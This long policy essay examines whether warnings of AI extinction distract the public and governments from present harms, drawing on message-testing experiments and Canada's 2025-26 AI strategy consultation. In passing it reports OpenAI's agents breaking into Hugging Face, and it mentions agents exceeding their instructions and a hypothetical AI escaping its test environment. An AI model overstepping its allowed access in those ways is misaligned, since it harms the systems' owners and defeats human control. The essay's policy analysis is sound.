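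Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and Gilardi repeated this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But the ratings show only that participants thought immediate harms were more likely, as might be expected when many had already happened. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. People may still worry more about the less likely harm, as a homeowner may worry more about a fire than a more likely burglary. The ratings also date from two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so people may now think loss of control is more likely than they did then.

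Because participants scored each risk separately, the ratings also don't show which risk they would put first. A ranking would be more useful to a minister who has time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, opinions on how important other social issues are, and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

### Why public opinion does not settle it

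The evidence on individual opinion, then, counts against the distraction hypothesis. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, reaches the same conclusion but says that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

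Warnings of catastrophe can draw a regulator away from present harms even if the public remains just as worried about them. Suppose an agency has 20 staff working on discrimination by algorithms, and ministers tell it to start testing frontier models. If it moves eight of them to the new work, 12 remain on discrimination. If ministers pay for eight new posts instead, the discrimination team keeps all 20. A survey of public attitudes couldn't distinguish these cases. A researcher would need staff lists, budgets and parliamentary timetables from before and after the change, and some idea of what the agency would otherwise have done, since it might have cut the discrimination team anyway.

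*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. Its warning shows that some legislators considered distraction a danger, but not that it had occurred.

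*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, offers more recent evidence. The committee found that the British government had taken important steps against some risks, especially to national security, while the law protecting people from discrimination and invasions of privacy by AI was patchy and confused. No single body coordinates regulation. A critic like West would expect this pattern. However, the committee says that the government had focused mainly on economic growth, and a government that cared only about growth might have left the same gaps even if no one had warned it about extinction.

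### Worrying, supporting a rule and doing something

Campaigners have a different complaint, that warnings of extinction don't get people to act. Assessing it requires separating concern about a risk, support for regulating it and willingness to do something about it, such as sign a petition. These can differ a lot. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of the 1,007 likely voters polled wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI and publishes its polling to inform policymakers. Agreeing that there should be an off switch takes a few seconds, and few of those voters will have written to Congress about it.

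Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue. They separately measured what people believed about AI's economic effects, what policies they wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. People knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted government intervention. Yet AI had not produced a large political movement, which suggests that pessimism and demand for policy are not enough to create one.

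Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to explain this gap. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, says that the AI safety movement has been unable to turn passive concern into participation, and promises campaigners and funders evidence they can use immediately. The lab planned to test messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It also warned that messages that work in an experiment may not work in real campaigns, a limitation that applies to every study of this kind.

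The British trial followed in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes it as a preregistered, randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about AI harms. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

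The top harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did much worse than the environment, not that 14% of people would act on it, and the gap is hard to convert into numbers of people or signatures. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is impressive, but that figure covers everyone in the trial. The most useful number for a campaigner would be the signing rate among people who read about extinction, compared with the rate among those who read about the environment.

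The entrepreneur adds evidence from outside the trial, comparing the 300 people at the London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. The comparison isn't fair, because marching takes most of a day and signing takes a minute, and the petitioners had a specific building to stop. But it does illustrate how much easier it is to organise people around something local that they can defeat.

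### Jobs, children and extinction

Extinction also ranked last in an American study. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

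The method is called maximum difference scaling, and in its simplest form a message's score is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

The 1,063 people saw 60 messages each, and every message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores should be fairly stable. Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children came second and scored the most consistently. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

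Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average out at about zero whatever people think. Some themes would score below zero even if all 18 messages moved people to protest, or if none did. The test therefore shows that messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, but not that messages about extinction have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which sentences people chose, not whether they acted. Their focus groups also give some reason for caution about the jobs messages, since people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

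Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and the team argues that society needs policies against catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Their strategy is to build pressure for regulation through everyday worries, because they think direct warnings fail. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with things remote from their own lives. The message test could not distinguish between these explanations, and its result would have been the same if people had simply thought extinction unlikely.

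They also had a reason to want a clear result, though no obvious reason to want extinction to lose. Some of their background evidence is less clear than their conclusion. They cite polls, including Seismic's, as showing that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%, but the entrepreneur's essay says Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both accounts use Seismic's polling to argue that catastrophe is the wrong message.

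The ranking also doesn't divide neatly into present harms and advanced-system risks. Weapons of mass destruction, an advanced-system risk, did better than inequality and mental health. One odd message lowered the score for mental health by saying that AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. With only three messages per theme, the choice of messages matters a good deal, as does the choice of themes. Jobs ranked first for Trippenbach and colleagues, who left out the environment. In the British trial, the environment won easily and jobs came well behind it.

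Successful messages may differ from unsuccessful ones in how concrete they are. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim raised concern about AI, and an analysis attributed this effect to the stories' vividness. The most compelling story had a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which is about as advanced a risk as weapons of mass destruction but happened to a particular person. A message about a child and a message about the whole species differ in both the kind of risk and the vividness, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to either alone.

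The Hugging Face break-in gave campaigners a concrete example of harm. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups the following month for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The firm had expected that starting with AI's current problems would earn enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks. It found that participants also needed a real example of harm before those risks seemed plausible, and that describing the break-in helped considerably. The description also reminded them of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Focus groups can't measure how many people would change their minds, but these are a reason not to treat the 2025 ranking as permanent.

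Research on climate change also suggests caution about claiming that doom doesn't motivate people. In an experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries, described on the website Resilience, a gloomy message was more effective than several others at getting people to share information about climate change on social media, which is a small act, like signing a petition.

None of these mobilisation studies directly tested for distraction by showing people a message about extinction and then measuring whether they became less willing to act on jobs or discrimination. But if warnings of extinction are so bad at mobilising the public, they are unlikely to be drawing many volunteers away from campaigns about present harms. Legislators may respond differently. The same essay that calls extinction the least mobilising message reports that ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings of catastrophe to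 persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Any distraction is therefore more likely in Parliament than among the public.

### From a frame to a rule

The headline experiments measured beliefs, and most of the mobilisation research measured action. Support for a particular rule matters more than either to a government deciding whether to regulate. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether framing could change that support. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a short text saying that AI saves energy, one saying that its electricity consumption rivals that of whole nations, or nothing. In each of the first two groups, some people saw the text attributed to a scientist and others to a journalist.

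The texts had a large effect on beliefs. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (it will help), the group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, enough to turn mild optimism into mild pessimism. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

Support for regulation changed much less. People who had read nothing already leaned towards stricter environmental rules for AI companies, scoring 41.7 on a similar scale. The negative text added 5.4 points, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs. The positive text subtracted 4.2, which was not significant at the 5% level, although the abstract lists lower support for regulation among the text's effects. Perhaps people who already want rules don't need to be told the problem is serious, or perhaps their views on regulation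 depend more on how much they trust companies and governments.

The positive text had a much larger effect on another policy, raising support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. The text was about saving energy in buildings, so the subsidy followed directly from what people had just read. This fits Entman's idea that a frame can recommend a remedy as well as diagnose a problem. It also suggests that an official's example will raise support most for the policy closest to it. A story about an AI system that escaped its test environment might raise support for containment rules but have little effect on support for AI regulation in general.

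In one of Brodeur and colleagues' secondary results, people who read about a present harm, AI's electricity use, also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, by 10.5 points. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about extinction, and respondents could have understood "humanity" in many ways, but worries seem to have risen together here rather than displaced one another. Only the negative text had this wider effect, which may be because it was about AI in general while the positive text was about particular devices.

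### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an audience that had chosen the subject, as people who answer consultations do and people who read a paragraph in an online survey do not. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares also ran the audience survey, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

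Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from "roughly a coin flip" (40% to 60%) to "more likely than not" (60% to 80%). Because people chose from broad bands, the shift in the median overstates the change. The average rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

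The people who had heard least about the subject were the most likely to change their answers. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven gave a higher answer and one a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one, perhaps because they were better able to weigh the counterarguments, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

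The survey had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to an argument may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Nobody asked the audience about discrimination, jobs or privacy, so the survey can't show whether greater concern about extinction reduced their concern about other issues. It is mainly useful here for comparing newcomers with people who already knew the arguments.

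### Carrying the results over to a consultation

Organised groups that answer a consultation are more like the people at Harvard who had heard a great deal than like members of an online panel. A trade union or an AI-safety institute has usually settled its position before officials publish their questions, and several people may revise its response over weeks. A few paragraphs in a background paper are unlikely to change what such an organisation believes. Hoes and Gilardi, like Brodeur and colleagues, measured effects minutes after people had read a text, so the sizes of those effects can't be applied to organised groups.

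The finding that warnings of extinction don't distract people from present harms may carry over better to consultations. If people with no settled views don't become less worried about bias after reading about extinction, there is little reason to expect an equality charity to do so after years of campaigning on bias. An official who wants to add a question on loss of control need not worry that merely mentioning it will make respondents care less about discrimination.

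But a consultation can change what organisations write without changing what they believe. Suppose the same charity can spare two days of one employee's time. If officials ask six questions, all on discrimination, the employee spends both days on them. If three of the six are about frontier AI, the employee might skip those and send in half as much on discrimination, or might answer all six badly. Officials then receive less evidence about present harms, even though the charity is as concerned about them as before. The headline experiments could not have detected this, because rating one more risk took participants only a few seconds.

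Framing could also affect who responds to a consultation. The mobilisation studies are more relevant here than the opinion experiments. The essay on extinction recommends getting thousands of people to answer the same consultation in the same week. If messages about jobs and the environment recruit more volunteers than messages about extinction, such campaigns will produce responses mostly about present harms, whatever the questionnaire emphasises.

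Governments could test some of this directly by sending two versions of a questionnaire to organisations chosen at random, but they would need many responses. Suppose 20% of organisations would mention loss of control in response to one version and 30% in response to the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, officials would need about 290 responses to each version, or 580 in all. Organisations also talk to each other, and an umbrella group that received one version could easily circulate it to members who had received the other. Varying the order of questions on an online form for individuals would be more practical, but it would leave out the organisations.

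## Canada's AI strategy consultation, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what should go into a new national AI strategy, which it published the following June. It also released the questions, the answers, the reports of an expert panel and an official summary, so outsiders can trace a concern through each stage and see where officials dropped it. The case can rule out some explanations, but it cannot prove that framing had an effect, because nobody ran a second consultation with different questions for comparison.

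### What the minister wanted beforehand

Canada had no general law on AI in 2025. A previous government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had died early that year. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, was in no hurry to replace it. The law professor Michael Geist recalls in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that Solomon began by saying the previous government had "over-indexed" on its plans to regulate.

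On 26 September, five days before the consultation opened, Solomon announced that the strategy would speed up the building of AI infrastructure, "drive economy-wide adoption and help build the strongest economy in the G7", according to Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*. He also appointed a Task Force, which eventually had 28 members, to write expert reports.

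### Twenty-six questions

The ministry in charge was Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED. It gave the public from 1 to 31 October to answer 26 open questions under eight themes, one of which was safe AI and public trust. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary, reproduces them all. They fall into four groups according to what they take for granted:

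| What the question takes for granted | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canada should have more AI research, use, companies or computing power | 17 | "Where is the greatest potential for impactful AI adoption in Canada?" |
| AI brings risks or needs rules | 4 | "What are the emerging security risks associated with AI" |
| People need more skills or knowledge | 3 | "How can we enhance AI literacy in Canada" |
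| Government should promote trust in AI, or use AI for defence | 2 | "Where can AI better position Canada's protection and defence?" |

Another reader might classify one or two of these questions differently. One of the 17, for example, asks how research can stay "ethically grounded" as well as competitive. But no question asks whether Canada should adopt AI faster, or which uses it should forbid. Only two questions contain the word "risks". None mentions privacy, lost jobs, the environment or loss of control, and "biases" appears once, in a question about AI literacy. The questionnaire therefore favoured growth over both present harms and the risks of advanced systems, without favouring either of those over the other.

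Respondents could write whatever they liked, but officials had added prompts in brackets after the questions. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces them. The prompts for the question on building trust include "drivers of public and business mistrust" and "educational and literacy strategies to foster informed confidence", which suggests that mistrust comes partly from ignorance. Officials introduced the prompts with "i.e." ("that is"), though they presumably meant "for example", so a literal-minded respondent could have taken them as the limits of the question. ISED left the prompts out when it reprinted the questions in its summary, so readers of the summary see a more open questionnaire than respondents did.

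The bar association wrote that AI had created "an existential challenge for humanity" and doubted that profit-maximising companies should lead the response, but it wrote this under a question about attracting talent. Its answers to the three questions on safety and trust are mostly about telling people when AI is involved, explaining decisions, human review and audits. An official who read only those answers would have missed the existential concern.

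ISED received about 64,600 answers from 11,300 respondents, an average of 5.7 each, so most respondents must have skipped more than half of the 26 questions. The summary does not report how many people answered each question.

### The boycott

In October more than 160 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections, women's shelters and many academics, refused to take part. In their open letter (BCCLA, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*), they objected to the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing, and prioritization of business and economic interests". They asked ministers to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite the survey and appoint a more representative Task Force.

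The criticism that the consultation's framing was predetermined is more convincing than the criticism that its language was leading. Few of the 26 questions push people towards a particular answer, although one asks what would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". In most of them, the government takes the goal as given and asks how to reach it. In *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*, Jenna Fung complained on behalf of the digital-rights group OpenMedia that the government had asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. That is a slight exaggeration, since four of the 26 questions covered them.

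Some critics still engaged with the government. Another open letter, *Canada's Next Chapter in AI*, commended its "decisive action" and asked for more inclusion. OpenMedia signed the boycott letter but still sent ministers its views on 5 November, after the deadline.

ISED did not extend the public deadline, although the Task Force's own reports did not appear until February. The government's one concession, which the law professor Teresa Scassa describes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, was to hurriedly add a Black law student to the Task Force after Black scholars protested in a separate letter that it had no Black members. Scassa notes that the official summary does not mention the controversy. Journalists later asked the minister's office how it had weighted the responses. A spokesperson did not comment on the weighting, but referred them to the published summary and data and said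 that the government was strengthening its engagement with underrepresented groups, according to *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

The signatories had their own framing, a list of ten groups of harms that included wage discrimination by algorithm, data centres' use of water and energy, racism, pornographic deepfakes, chatbots linked to teenage suicides, and surveillance. Loss of control is not on the list. The nearest items are autonomous weapons, listed as an example of algorithmic racism, and AI agents, listed as a threat to privacy. In one entry, the signatories come close to the distraction hypothesis by accusing prominent AI enthusiasts of promoting a vision of the future at the expense of people whom AI harms today.

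A survey rewritten around the letter's list of harms that had "already emerged" would have treated advanced-system risks no differently than ISED's survey did. The list was still a reasonable way to accuse a minister of ignoring those harms, and the signatories said it was incomplete. They also used polling loosely. They wrote that between half and 85% of people in Canada see AI as a threat, want it regulated or worry about its effects, but someone could easily hold one of these opinions without the others.

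The boycotters then held a rival People's Consultation on AI from 21 January to 15 March 2026. It was broader than ISED's in one important way, because the organisers asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how. They welcomed anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, but their background material covered AI's current implications. Eighteen statements from supporters accompany ICLMG's launch announcement, *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026), and none mentions humans losing control of AI. One supporter said that "AI's real existential threat is to democracy itself", using the language of extinction to describe a different danger.

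The boycott cannot have changed the totals much, because all 160 signatories together would have made up less than 1.5% of respondents. It probably did lower the quality of the responses, since a women's shelter or a refugee agency can describe cases that most individuals have never come across. Staying out also allows officials to report truthfully that they heard little from these organisations, which may think they have little to lose if they believe ministers have already decided.

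### Where the AI-safety groups went

Groups concerned about advanced AI systems were active in Canada at the time, mostly outside the consultation. On 21 October, while the consultation was open, AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI governance and safety, released a white paper titled *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025). It warned that companies were racing to build AI smarter than humans and that the government might have less than 18 months to act (AIGS Canada, 2025). It called a global solution Canada's "only option" (Tessari L'Allié, 2025) and recommended treating AI development as a strategic emergency, leading the international response, and preparing the country for AI-powered cyberattacks and lasting job losses (AI Governance Tracker).

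Witnesses from AI-safety organisations went further before a House of Commons committee. One of them, Leahy, asked Canada to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its soil, arguing that it could overpower even the country's national security apparatus. Leahy also wanted an international agreement to restrict steps towards superintelligence, such as AI that improves itself.

These proposals would have been hard to fit into ISED's form. None of the 26 questions concerns international agreements or limits on what companies may build, and the proposals would have fit best under a question on how to "mitigate future threats" to security. The white paper was addressed to federal political leaders and did not follow the eight themes. AIGS Canada says the government adopted the top recommendation in its 2023 and 2024 white papers. If so, AIGS Canada had good reason to think a white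 paper would work better than a web form.

### Four language models read the answers

ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, a date given in Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). Officials first ran the answers through survey software that picks out keywords, topics and positive or negative sentiment. They also built what they called a classification pipeline out of four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into a taxonomy, meaning a set list of themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and reported that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Some of the models' own text then went into the summary unchanged. (ISED prints this disclosure twice in a row in almost the same words, so the final proofreading must have been hasty.)

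The categories used to sort answers frame a consultation a second time, because officials can count an answer only under a heading that exists. For example, a warning that companies may lose control of their most capable models would be counted separately only if the taxonomy had a heading for loss of control. If the closest heading were "safe AI and public trust", the warning would be grouped with complaints about chatbots that pose as people, and whoever drafts the summary would learn only that the public wants safer AI. ISED also classified answers by question and theme, so the bar association's remark about humanity could have ended up under "Research and talent", where the summary recommends scholarships and immigration reform.

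The 90% success rate does not rule this out. Suppose 0.5% of the answers, about 320, were about loss of control, and that the models misfiled every one of them but got 91% of the rest right:

overall success = 0.005 × 0 + 0.995 × 0.91 ≈ 0.905

If the system missed the entire subject, it would still pass the test at 90.5%. A success rate for each theme would reveal this, but ISED gave only the overall figure. It consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the expert reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions", so officials knew that small themes might disappear.

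The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, objected that ISED had not explained its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or what the human reviewers did. Respondents also could not opt out of having the models process their answers. These complaints are fair, and without the missing details nobody can check ISED's description of its reporting as "unbiased". Human readers also need headings, and they can overlook a subject that lacks one just as easily as the models can.

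Officials said that the models had saved months. At two minutes per answer, a team of six could have read all 64,600 answers in about ten weeks, or 2,150 hours of work in total. Sorting the answers and writing them up would have taken longer, but even with the models, ISED published its summary three months after the consultation closed. The government could have had people read every answer without an enormous delay.

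### What people wrote about anyway

ISED (2026) released the answers as a dataset on the same day as the summary, so others could check its work. BetaKit searched them for groups of related words and found language about economic growth in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. (The same article elsewhere gives 32% for ethical harms.) Words about environmental harm appeared in 27% and words about productivity in 21%. The most common group was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically".

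Word counts like these are crude because they count a person who fears for privacy the same as one who thinks privacy rules are too strict. Some respondents will also have repeated words from the questions, such as "ethically". Even so, respondents used about as much language about harm as about growth, although the questionnaire had 17 questions about growth and four about risks.

The environment is the clearest example because no question mentioned it, but ISED reported environmental concerns under seven of the eight themes, all except security. Respondents must have raised it unprompted, and often enough that both the models and the staff picked it up. In its *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*, OpenMedia told ministers that its supporters' priorities could not be reflected "due to the framing" of the consultation. That was too pessimistic, because its supporters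 worried most about creators, control of Canadian data, the environment and misinformation, and the official summary includes all four.

Loss of control, extinction and superintelligence do not appear in the summary or in ISED's account of the 32 expert reports. The closest items in the summary are calls for "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person oversees the AI, and for unspecified "threat containment policies".

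ISED's summary may omit risks from advanced AI systems because hardly anyone wrote about them, which would fit the surveys in which few people named AI catastrophe without a prompt. Or people may have written about them, and the sorting absorbed their answers into broader themes. BetaKit's count does not help, because it had no category for these risks. A researcher could search the dataset for terms such as "superintelligence" and "lose control", read the matching answers, and see where ISED put them in its summary. Until someone does, the omission is weak evidence about what Canadians think.

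### Consensus in the summary, disagreement in the reports

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist made a similar check on the 32 expert reports, which the government had also published. He gave them all to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the results with ISED's account. The experts had said bluntly that Canada was good at research but bad at turning it into products, and some blamed slow government procurement, or grants that shielded companies from the market. ISED turned this into a list of parallel priorities with few trade-offs.

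On safety, the experts agreed that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others feared that broad rules would hold back Canadian companies and fail to reach technology built abroad. Geist found that trust had become a settled objective in the summary.

Geist was comparing two AI-generated summaries and had asked specifically for disagreements, so it isn't surprising that he found some. ISED may have given its models a different task. But BetaKit reporters who read every expert report, nearly 350 pages in all, also got a "fractured" picture, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't only a product of Geist's prompt.

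Scassa compared the body of the summary with its conclusions. In the body, respondents call for "meaningful regulation", and for "strict regulation" of generative AI with penalties for companies that break the rules. In the conclusions, Scassa found only "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks, and a consensus on certification, audits and AI literacy. Without a law to back them, these measures amount largely to self-regulation. Scassa called the consensus "rather convenient" because the government was probably heading that way already.

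Scassa is mostly right but overlooked that the conclusions also call for "strict liability laws", in a sentence about security. Such laws would make companies pay for certain harms even if they had not been careless. The document also lists "risk-based regulation" among the key themes at the front. The calls for regulation became weaker by the end but did not disappear entirely.

Geist thought ISED had made the experts sound more united on trust and safety than they were, while Scassa thought it had made the public sound less keen on regulation than it was. These criticisms seem opposed, but both could result from ISED summarising a range of views as a moderate position. The conclusions contain little to disagree with and little guidance on what to do when growth and safety conflict.

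### From the summary to the strategy

The government launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. ISED then opened a further consultation, on transparency, which ran until 23 September, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. The background paper for it, ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, lists the laws and bills that the government had under way. Together, the documents show what became of each concern:

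| Concern | In the 2025 questions | In the 2026 summary | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | No | Yes | Introduced a privacy bill, C-36 |
| Children's safety | No | No | Introduced an online safety bill, C-34, covering social media and chatbots |
| Deepfakes and false information | No | Misinformation only | Passed measures on sexual deepfakes (C-16) and election misinformation (C-25) |
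| Bias | In a question on literacy | Yes | Promised protection from biased algorithms; C-36 would require more openness about automated decisions |
| Lost jobs | No | Yes | Promised training and up to 90,000 AI-related job opportunities |
| Environment | No | Yes | Promised clean energy and environmental standards for new data centres |
| Advanced systems | As unspecified "future threats" to security | Cybersecurity, but not loss of control | Promised $50 million for the AI Safety Institute and work with frontier companies; asked further questions |

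Whether the consultation asked about a concern made little difference to whether the government acted on it. The summary is not a reliable guide to what the government acted on either, since it omits children's safety, which still led to a bill. Geist notes that the government was reintroducing online safety legislation from an earlier attempt, so ministers did not need a consultation to suggest it.

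Privacy and harmful content got legislation, while jobs and the environment got programmes and promises, and there was no general AI law. Geist thought dropping the idea of a European-style AI Act was justifiable, but objected that privacy and online safety bills would not deal with automated hiring decisions or police use of AI. The strategy therefore left gaps in the regulation of both present harms and advanced systems, with no sign that concern about one had displaced concern about the other.

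ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) covers advanced systems, though they had barely featured in the consultation. In it, the government promises to work with frontier companies to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". The AI Safety Institute is to receive $50 million to track emerging risks, conduct research and evaluate models. A programme that helps artists use AI gets the same amount, while the expansion of a regional scheme to spread AI adoption gets $500 million. Budgets are only a rough guide to priorities, because a strict law can cost very little.

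The strategy comes closest to addressing loss of control on a page about LawZero, a non-profit that AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Officials praise its part in the effort to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". But they put the page in the chapter on building up Canadian companies, beside a profile of Cohere, so work on the danger appears mainly as an area in which Canada can excel.

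Officials treated public fear of AI as an obstacle to adoption. In a passage on why so few people and businesses use AI, the strategy cites a finding that half of Canadians regard it as a threat to humanity. Officials conclude that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on adoption. They could have used the same figure to argue for limits on frontier AI.

The transparency consultation gave respondents more opportunity to raise serious risks. ISED asked whether people were concerned about AI agents, how to define a serious AI incident, and whether the public knew enough about "potential future harms". The background paper warns that agents may go beyond their instructions, and that the consequences could grow as agents become more powerful. However, its main example is a shopping agent that orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. Li and colleagues' experiments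 suggest that an example like this would prompt comments about refunds. Respondents had a more serious example available, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, well before the deadline.

When ISED introduced the second consultation, it told respondents that polls and the 2025 results showed Canadians were particularly concerned about privacy, lost jobs, false information and the environment. Any concerns lost in sorting the 2025 responses were therefore also missing from the official account of public concern in 2026.

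### The questions or the minister

Solomon's aims would explain much of this even if the framing had no effect. The September 2025 statement promised infrastructure, adoption and economic strength, and the strategy emphasizes all three. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the official takeaways echoed much of what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney had already been advocating.

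The four aims that ISED put to the public in October do less to explain the prominence of safety. Trust and safety came last among them, but protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars. The many responses about harm may have contributed, and so may events. Before the strategy appeared, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person behind a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and Solomon pressed the company for better safety measures. Solomon also met Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could expose weaknesses in secure computer systems. That meeting is a more likely source of the promise to work with frontier companies than anything in the summary.

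The timing is a reason to doubt that the consultation led to the privacy bill. Fung reported that Solomon had signalled rules on privacy, deepfakes and children's data in late 2025, before ISED published what it had heard. The order of the pillars may not reflect much of a change in thinking either, because officials justify safety in the strategy mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

The consultation is more likely to have influenced the strategy's plans for certification. Respondents asked for certification standards, ISED reported the request, and the government promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification programme in the strategy, which Geist describes as voluntary. Scassa may still be right to suspect that ministers were already heading in this direction. Solomon had originally meant to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, so officials probably had a draft before the summary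 was finished. If that draft doesn't include certification, the public's responses may have led officials to add it.

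## Britain and the European Union: risks added after the consultations

Canada's ministers wanted growth before they asked the public about it, so it is hard to tell how much their questions mattered. Britain and the European Union are a harder test of the power of framing, because both ended up governing something they had barely asked about. They consulted mainly on the harms of ordinary AI in use but later singled out the most capable models for special attention, so the framing of their consultations did not fix what they went on to govern.

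### The British white paper of 2023

The British government set out its policy proposals in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023 and took comments until 21 June. Officials described AI by two characteristics rather than giving it a rigid legal definition. "Adaptivity" means that systems trained on data can draw inferences their programmers did not foresee. "Autonomy" means that some systems can make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control. Officials wrote that the combination can make AI hard to explain, predict or control.

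The definition would have been a good start to a discussion of losing control of AI, but officials illustrated it with a customer-service chatbot, software that assesses patients' symptoms, and an image generator. Their six examples of risk were a pornographic deepfake, an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, a biased credit check, household devices that record conversations, disinformation, and cyberattacks by unskilled hackers. The gravest risks from advanced systems appear in a box about government monitoring. A central team would track "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) and threats to biosecurity.

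The proposed rules were five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and ways to contest decisions and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, at first without any new law, and would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This works much better for a biased lending tool, which a financial regulator can take charge of, than for a general-purpose model, which exists before anyone has decided what to use it for. Officials admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but thought it "premature" to take specific action on them.

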